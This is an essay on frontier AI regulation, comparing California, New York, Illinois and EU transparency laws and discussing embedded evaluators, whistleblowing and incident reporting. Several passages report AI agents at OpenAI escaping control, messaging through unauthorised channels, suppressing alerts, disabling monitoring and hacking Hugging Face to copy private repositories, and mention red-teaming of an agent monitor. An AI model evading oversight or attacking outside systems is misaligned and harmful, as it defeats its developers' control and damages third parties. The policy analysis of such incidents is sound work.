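California's SB 53 defines two tiers of developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, this is enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This includes affiliates' revenue, so a start-up controlled by a large technology company can fall into this tier even if its own sales are low.

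Every frontier developer must publish a few basic facts with each new model, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The penalty clause, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), also applies only to large developers.

METR compared the four laws in July 2026. These are the main rules for the developers with the heaviest duties:

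| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions |
| Public documents | Safety framework, and risk summaries with each new model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted annual audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
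| Confidential documents | Incident reports, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework, full model report and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

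The three states also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's detailed duties come from a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that declines to sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. According to EU guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta declined to sign, so it could have to tell officials more than its rivals do.

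An EU model report describes a model's architecture and capabilities, which would interest a competitor, but it goes to the European AI Office. Competitors can read more under the American state laws, which require developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries. But all three states keep reports on internal use confidential, so their laws don't force a developer to tell rivals about its unreleased models.

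All four laws use training compute to decide who is covered, but most frontier developers keep that number secret, so outsiders often can't be sure which companies have passed the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who meets them. The department will also have to decide how broad the definitions should be. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens developers of fairly harmless models.

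New York's law was originally more demanding. The bill the legislature passed required reasonable safety protocols, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the bill also once contained an audit requirement, which lawmakers dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought the act closer to California's, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

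### Enforcement so far

California's most prominent case against a frontier developer relies on much older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, and accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

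Bonta is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. A single violation of SB 53 can bring a fine of $1 million. An unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another statute, so the case might still involve SB 53.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack reportable under SB 53. This is understandable given how the law defines a critical safety incident. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk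 of catastrophe. An attack that injured nobody could easily fall outside all of these categories. Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead.

The EU's Code might have covered the attack, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. OpenAI said experimental models were involved, so it could argue that the European duty didn't apply either.

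The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times during testing, although the company had made only 27 cases public. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

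OpenAI says it has been transparent about the incident and has strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet tested either side's account.

### Whether a duty on everyone protects the honest developer

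A developer that discloses alone gives its rivals information and gets none back. Suppose two companies are equally advanced. If one publishes its safety practices, it loses 10 units of competitive advantage to the other, but gains 4 in goodwill. The first company's result depends on what both do:

| | Rival publishes | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes | 4 | −6 |
| Company stays silent | 10 | 0 |

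Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent and get 0. If a law makes both publish, each gets 4. This is the best competitive argument for a mandate, and it is why a company might want the law to require something it wouldn't do alone.

The result changes if one company is ahead. Suppose the leader's information is worth 10 to its rival, but the rival's is worth only 2 to the leader. If both publish, the leader gets −10 + 2 + 4 = −4 and the rival gets 10 − 2 + 4 = 12, so the leader would be better off if neither published. Requiring every company to publish therefore works best for information that rivals can't use much, such as who can stop a release or how many training changes a human reviews.

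There is some evidence that mandates make reluctant companies disclose more, since five large developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. There is no good evidence yet on how this affected their competitive positions, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and companies' market shares depend far more on the quality of their models.

The existing laws also do less to equalise conditions between competing developers than they seem to. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 would let a company say that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The law therefore removes the competitive disadvantage of publishing a framework, but leaves much of the disadvantage of writing a demanding one.

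The suit against OpenAI shows a similar problem with disclosing incidents. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A rival that had found the same behaviour and kept quiet would have given the state less to cite. Requiring every developer to report such incidents, even when nobody was hurt, would protect honest developers better than the current high reporting threshold does.

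Lawmakers could also reward disclosure instead of requiring it. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would give developers a strong reason to publish, but it would also weaken one of the main ways that disclosure can cost a careless company money. A company could also earn the protection with a fairly weak protocol.

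### Whether compliance costs favour large companies

Writing a safety framework takes lawyers and safety staff, and a company with a hundred times the revenue doesn't need a framework a hundred times as long. Suppose full compliance costs any developer $2 million a year, and the basic report for smaller developers costs $100,000. These are invented figures, but they show what the $500 million threshold does:

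| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if all have full duties | Cost as a share of revenue with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $501 million would pay about 0.4 percent of its revenue. The threshold therefore moves the heaviest burden from the smallest companies to those just above the line. As a share of revenue, their burden is still about 100 times the giant's, but only a tenth of what the smallest company would have faced without the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the line at $100 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*. At that level, the share could have reached 2 percent.

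Few companies with $50 million in revenue would be covered, because coverage also requires training a model with 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours for this. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A company that can raise this much from investors can probably afford legal help with compliance.

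Under the revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a safety framework or tell California about the risks of using the model internally. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company with low revenue can still be at the frontier. A test based on compute spending would cover such a laboratory while still exempting most start-ups.

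Fines can favour large companies too. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a company's revenue if it makes $500 million, and 0.002 percent if it makes $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a developer with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also charges each large developer an annual fee to fund the running of the law. The fee is a "pro rata share", but the Act doesn't say whether this depends on revenue. If the state divided $5 million equally among five developers, each would pay $1 million regardless of size.

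Opponents of these laws object to their costs but have not measured them. Aodhan Downey, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, writes that an audit requirement would create inflexible costs without making AI safer, but gives no figures for what developers would spend. The association represents some of the largest technology companies, which would probably not oppose such laws if they expected protection from smaller rivals. But the NYU Stern Center notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry campaign against the Illinois law. They may have supported its aims, or thought they could bear the costs more easily than others could.

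The concern about small companies seems overstated for the current state laws. Companies growing past $500 million in revenue are the most likely to notice the cost of complying, and even they would probably spend much more on a single training run.

### Whether domestic rules help foreign and open-weight developers

SB 53 doesn't exempt foreign companies or those that release their models' weights. It defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained, wherever it is based, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. A Chinese company with enough compute and revenue therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

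Open weights widen this gap. An American cloud company can host a foreign model and sell access to it without owing a safety framework for it, because the company didn't train the model and so isn't its frontier developer. A Californian business could therefore use a powerful model for which nobody under the state's jurisdiction has published a risk assessment. The EU has more leverage because its rules apply to any sufficiently large model that a company deploys there, wherever the model was developed.

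How much a foreign developer gains by avoiding compliance depends on what its competitors must disclose. Compliance at $2 million a year would be a negligible expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, so avoiding it would save little. A foreign developer can also read American frameworks without publishing its own, but the laws require summaries and allow redactions, so it would learn little that would improve its models. It could learn far more by using its rivals' products, as the dispute over distillation suggests. The advantage would be larger if American law required companies to publish their training methods or detailed capability figures.

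Chinese companies that release model weights, such as DeepSeek, have not published safety frameworks, so disclosure is uneven between countries. This does not show that these companies have gained customers as a result. A developer without a public framework may still have disclosed one to officials, because the EU's Code allows a company to give them its full framework without publishing it.

There is no direct evidence that transparency laws have moved customers or investment to foreign or open-weight developers. Such evidence would be hard to find so soon, because customers may also choose these developers for their prices or to run models on their own computers. Researchers could follow customers who switched and check whether their old suppliers had raised prices or delayed releases because of a disclosure law.

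### Whether differing state laws burden new entrants

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a federal statute that would replace many state rules with national ones. One of his arguments is that a small company can't keep up with different requirements in every state, while a large one can hire people to do it. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* makes a similar case against a "confusing patchwork" and notes that Congress has overridden state rules in aviation, railways, and food and drug safety.

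Lawyers disagree about how well the word "patchwork" describes the frontier AI laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), write that Illinois has added to an emerging patchwork of laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), observes that the same law closely mirrors California's. The similarity was deliberate, because Illinois lawmakers wanted to help establish a de facto national standard and industry lobbyists had urged them to, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

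The second description is closer to the text. All three states use the same thresholds, and a developer could meet the different incident deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. But some differences add work. New York requires more detail in frameworks. Illinois requires risk summaries that computers can read, a yearly audit, and a disclosure statement naming the company's main owners, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

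Suppose again that one state's law costs $2 million a year to follow. If each of the other two states' laws adds 10 percent, a large developer pays $2.4 million. If each requires entirely separate work, it pays $6 million. For a company with $501 million in revenue, those totals are about 0.5 and 1.2 percent of revenue. A company with $50 million in revenue avoids most of these duties in all three states, so these laws are a poor example of a patchwork that hurts small entrants. California's training-data law is a better example because it covers companies of any size.

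The burden could grow if more states passed laws and those laws differed more from each other. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* warns of 50 inconsistent frameworks. It quotes Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, as saying that "the states shouldn't be doing this". Didech prefers a federal law, but evidently thought a state law was better than waiting for one.

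States can reduce duplicate reporting without waiting for Congress. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If states then agreed to accept each other's reports, a developer could write one instead of several. California can also let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois allows something similar, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

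### Federal proposals and developers' positions

Congress considered several proposals in 2026. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Senator Maria Cantwell has also proposed a framework. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws.

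In December 2023, Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers disclose, including about their training data. Coverage depended on how much people used a company's models, not on its revenue, so the bill could have reached much smaller companies than SB 53 does. Its fixed costs would therefore have been a more serious problem.

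Support for some kind of transparency mandate is fairly broad. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws.

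It is harder to decide whether a federal law should stop states from requiring more. A single standard would save developers some work, but if Congress copied SB 53 and overrode other state laws, Illinois would lose its audits and New York its more detailed frameworks. The cost savings calculated above are too small to justify that. Overriding state laws would be more attractive if the federal law set strong minimum requirements. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to want stricter rules than the White House does, so any bill may have to survive a veto.

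Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and Amodei has since called for stronger federal legislation. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed the EU's Code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. After its security incidents in 2026, OpenAI asked California for more regulation.

Google signed the EU's Code but said it was concerned about requirements that might expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling other parts of the EU's rules harmful to innovation. It is also fighting California's training-data law in court. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

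These positions partly follow the companies' interests. Anthropic already had one of the most detailed safety frameworks, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a company without one. OpenAI's request would have reduced the number of separate rules it had to follow. But a proposal can serve a company's interests and still be good, and a state can enforce a law against the company that asked for it as well as against its rivals.

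## Confidential disclosure to outside evaluators

A developer can have its claims checked by showing the evidence to an outside evaluator, who agrees to keep it confidential and publishes a conclusion. If this works, the public learns whether the developer has a risk under control, while competitors learn almost nothing about how it builds its models.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

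Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what an outside evaluator can add. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. But the company chose what to leave out, and few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two.

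### Evaluators and bank examiners

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps towards slowing AI development: embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination between governments. He calls the first step key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and wants evaluators to examine how companies train models as well as the finished models.

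Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds a technical argument. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also come too late to prevent harm from internal deployment. And much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. Apollo isn't a neutral party, since it would do some of the embedded evaluation itself, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

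Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Banking shows that an outsider can see confidential business information every day without passing it to competitors. But METR lacks bank supervisors' legal power. It can only write a report, while federal examiners in the United States can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can fine the bank, remove executives or order it to stop a practice.

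In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

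Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, because their agencies can act on those findings without telling the public. Outside evaluators can't compel a company to do anything, so their influence depends mostly on what they can publish.

A clean report is much weaker evidence of safety when the company can quietly suppress adverse findings. Suppose one developer in five has a serious safety problem, and an evaluator finds such problems 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator can always publish, a developer with a clean report has about a 2 percent chance of having a serious problem (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If the company can quietly suppress half of the adverse findings, that chance rises to about 12 percent (0.11 ÷ 0.91). It falls back to about 2 percent if the evaluator must omit those findings but can say that it left out something important, because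 readers can then distinguish a clean report from a censored one.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators the same access at his company in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

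The evaluators have published many of the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table also draws on the companies' statements and press reports.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
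|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic could decline individual requests in the first assessment. | Assessors see selected models, training records and monitoring systems. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more. |
| Scope | Ongoing assessments of risk across the company | A separate topic for each assessor, for six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo) |
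| Payment | METR took no fee for the first assessment but used free tokens. | Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI covers its computing costs. |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the first assessment. | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information. |
| Delay | METR published a week after the first assessment ended. | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance, and its protocols include disclosure periods. |
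| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models. |

The biggest difference is in access. METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools from company offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce says its access at OpenAI isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

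OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees it hasn't approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased with the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House commitments and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

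The four assessors have different jobs. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less assurance than an assessment meant mainly to inform outsiders.

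The new rules on publication are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required the company's written approval before a tester published anything and treated a tester's own findings about unreleased models as confidential. Under the new terms, according to statements that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

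Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but still can't publish anything about such models. This is a serious gap because the public has no other way to test them. A safety committee might act on a worrying result, but nobody outside would know whether it had.

Neither company has fully solved the problem of payment. METR and Transluce can avoid fees only because somebody else funds them. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside testers and never made payment depend on the results. That rules out the crudest form of influence, but evaluators, paid or unpaid, can still feel pressure to be agreeable if they want to be invited back.

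### What the evaluators have reported

METR's first long assessment at Anthropic ended on 29 October, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

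Readers can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

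McCandlish's argument is plausible for this subject, since a study of what speeds up AI research is partly a guide to speeding it up. The problem hardly arose earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was assessing the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions. It said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Confidential access therefore seems to give the public a checkable answer more easily about whether models act as their developers intend than about how fast they are improving.

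Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic publishes its own figures on this, so an independent check would have been especially useful. METR could at least tell the public that Anthropic had dropped the check, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

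METR depended on Anthropic's data. It worked from records and about fifteen interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. To mislead such an evaluator, a company would have to falsify its records or persuade staff to lie, which is possible but much harder than writing a misleading summary.

METR has nonetheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*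 (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These reviews are evidence against the view that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. They are weaker evidence that METR can act as a check on the company, because METR accepted the main conclusion both times and Anthropic could publish the criticism with little harm to itself. A finding that ought to delay a release would be a harder test of both organisations.

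At OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR reported in October that the pair had found several novel vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. This work preceded the November programme. Transluce was due to start its part of that programme only in early December, so it has no findings yet.

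Confidential information can also leak from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up a large bill for public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information and treated both incidents as near misses. It now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a worse breach could expose the secrets of two direct rivals.

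People who change jobs can also take confidential information with them. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had received a job offer from the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of such conflicts.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from a company's employees, so its independence depends partly on whether employees can talk freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

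The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, even with trusted evaluators, because they can leak it. But whoever is right, any other OpenAI employee who is unsure whether the rules allow a remark to an evaluator now has a strong reason to say nothing.

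The November programme makes the rules clearer, which may protect employees who follow them, but it also gives OpenAI more control. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard. But an employee who wants to report a problem that managers are hiding would have to do it with the company's knowledge. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the programme's conditions unacceptable.

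Whistleblower law leaves much of this gap open. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator. It also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team might not qualify, and a contractor wouldn't. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which may again exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

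A legislature could extend the protection to conversations with an approved evaluator who has agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. This would let employees correct a misleading account before the evaluator relies on it. It would do developers little competitive harm, since the evaluator may already be entitled to see the information.

### Whether audits can replace public disclosure

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) argues that audits do not always substitute for public disclosure. In METR's autumn assessment, for example, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, METR's own team was not unanimous about the result, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". If the evidence had been public, other researchers could have argued for a different reading, and an auditor's conclusion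 can't replace that criticism.

A small group of evaluators also can't ask every question. A hospital may want to know how often a model invents a dosage, which an evaluator looking for sabotage probably won't check.

The best reply is that without a confidential audit, there would often be no disclosure at all. Anthropic would not have published its estimates of progress in algorithms if METR had not taken part, and the public would have had only "not yet by a factor of 2". Transluce, itself an evaluator, writes that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight.

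The reply works only for information that is too sensitive to publish. A company shouldn't, for example, be able to tell only an auditor how many training changes a human reviews and then treat the public as informed. The case for secrecy also weakens over time. In one of the OpenAI contract excerpts from 2025, most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, though not those for trade secrets. Evaluators could ask for similar terms, so that the evidence behind a redacted conclusion becomes public once rivals can no longer gain much from it.

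### From voluntary access to legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI can both end their arrangements, or shrink them when the findings become inconvenient. Amodei wants the law to prevent this. His November legislative proposals include mandatory embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He wants a federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

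Illinois has gone furthest among the states with frontier AI laws, as it will require yearly audits from 2028. In California, two bills introduced in 2025 focused on the auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. SB 813, as introduced, let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and gave some legal protection to developers whose models passed.

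Registering auditors would help the public identify dishonest or incompetent ones, but it wouldn't give auditors access to anything. Certification gives developers a reason to open their records, because they gain protection from lawsuits. It also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, particularly if several compete for their business.

Whoever writes the next law will have to decide who chooses the evaluator, which probably matters more than who pays. American national banks pay the fees that fund their federal examiner, but a bank that dislikes its examination can't simply hire a different examiner.

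## Reporting failures and sharing safety findings with competitors

An evaluator who finds a failure inside one company can help that company fix it. Other developers may be about to make the same mistake, but they usually hear about the failure only if the company discloses it. By disclosing it, the company risks embarrassment and lawsuits and gains nothing, since it has already learned from the failure.

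Suppose a developer loses 20 units by reporting a failure, and the report saves each of its four rivals 8, or 32 in total. If all five developers each reported one failure, they would each come out 12 ahead, but each does better by keeping quiet. Developers face the same problem when deciding whether to publish their safety practices.

### How aviation encourages people to report mistakes

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

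The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have reported instead to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The FAA promises not to use the reports against the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

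Pilots can benefit from this arrangement because the FAA may discover the violation anyway. They also have to trust NASA to keep their names secret. The programme has collected well over a million reports, but nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons.

AI developers would be harder to protect than pilots. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies could have filed a report about hundreds of agents attacking a well-known platform. Developers also fear lawsuits from people they have harmed, and a regulator can't block those lawsuits without denying the victims compensation. The aviation model therefore suits near misses and faults found in testing better than attacks on outsiders. Aviation accidents go instead to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them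 independently and publishes its findings whether or not the airline agrees.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar messaging during a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's technical report adds that on 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff fixed the fault they knew about and reported it to the software's maker, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response didn't know how significant the messaging was.

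OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after another alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public a day later. By then Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

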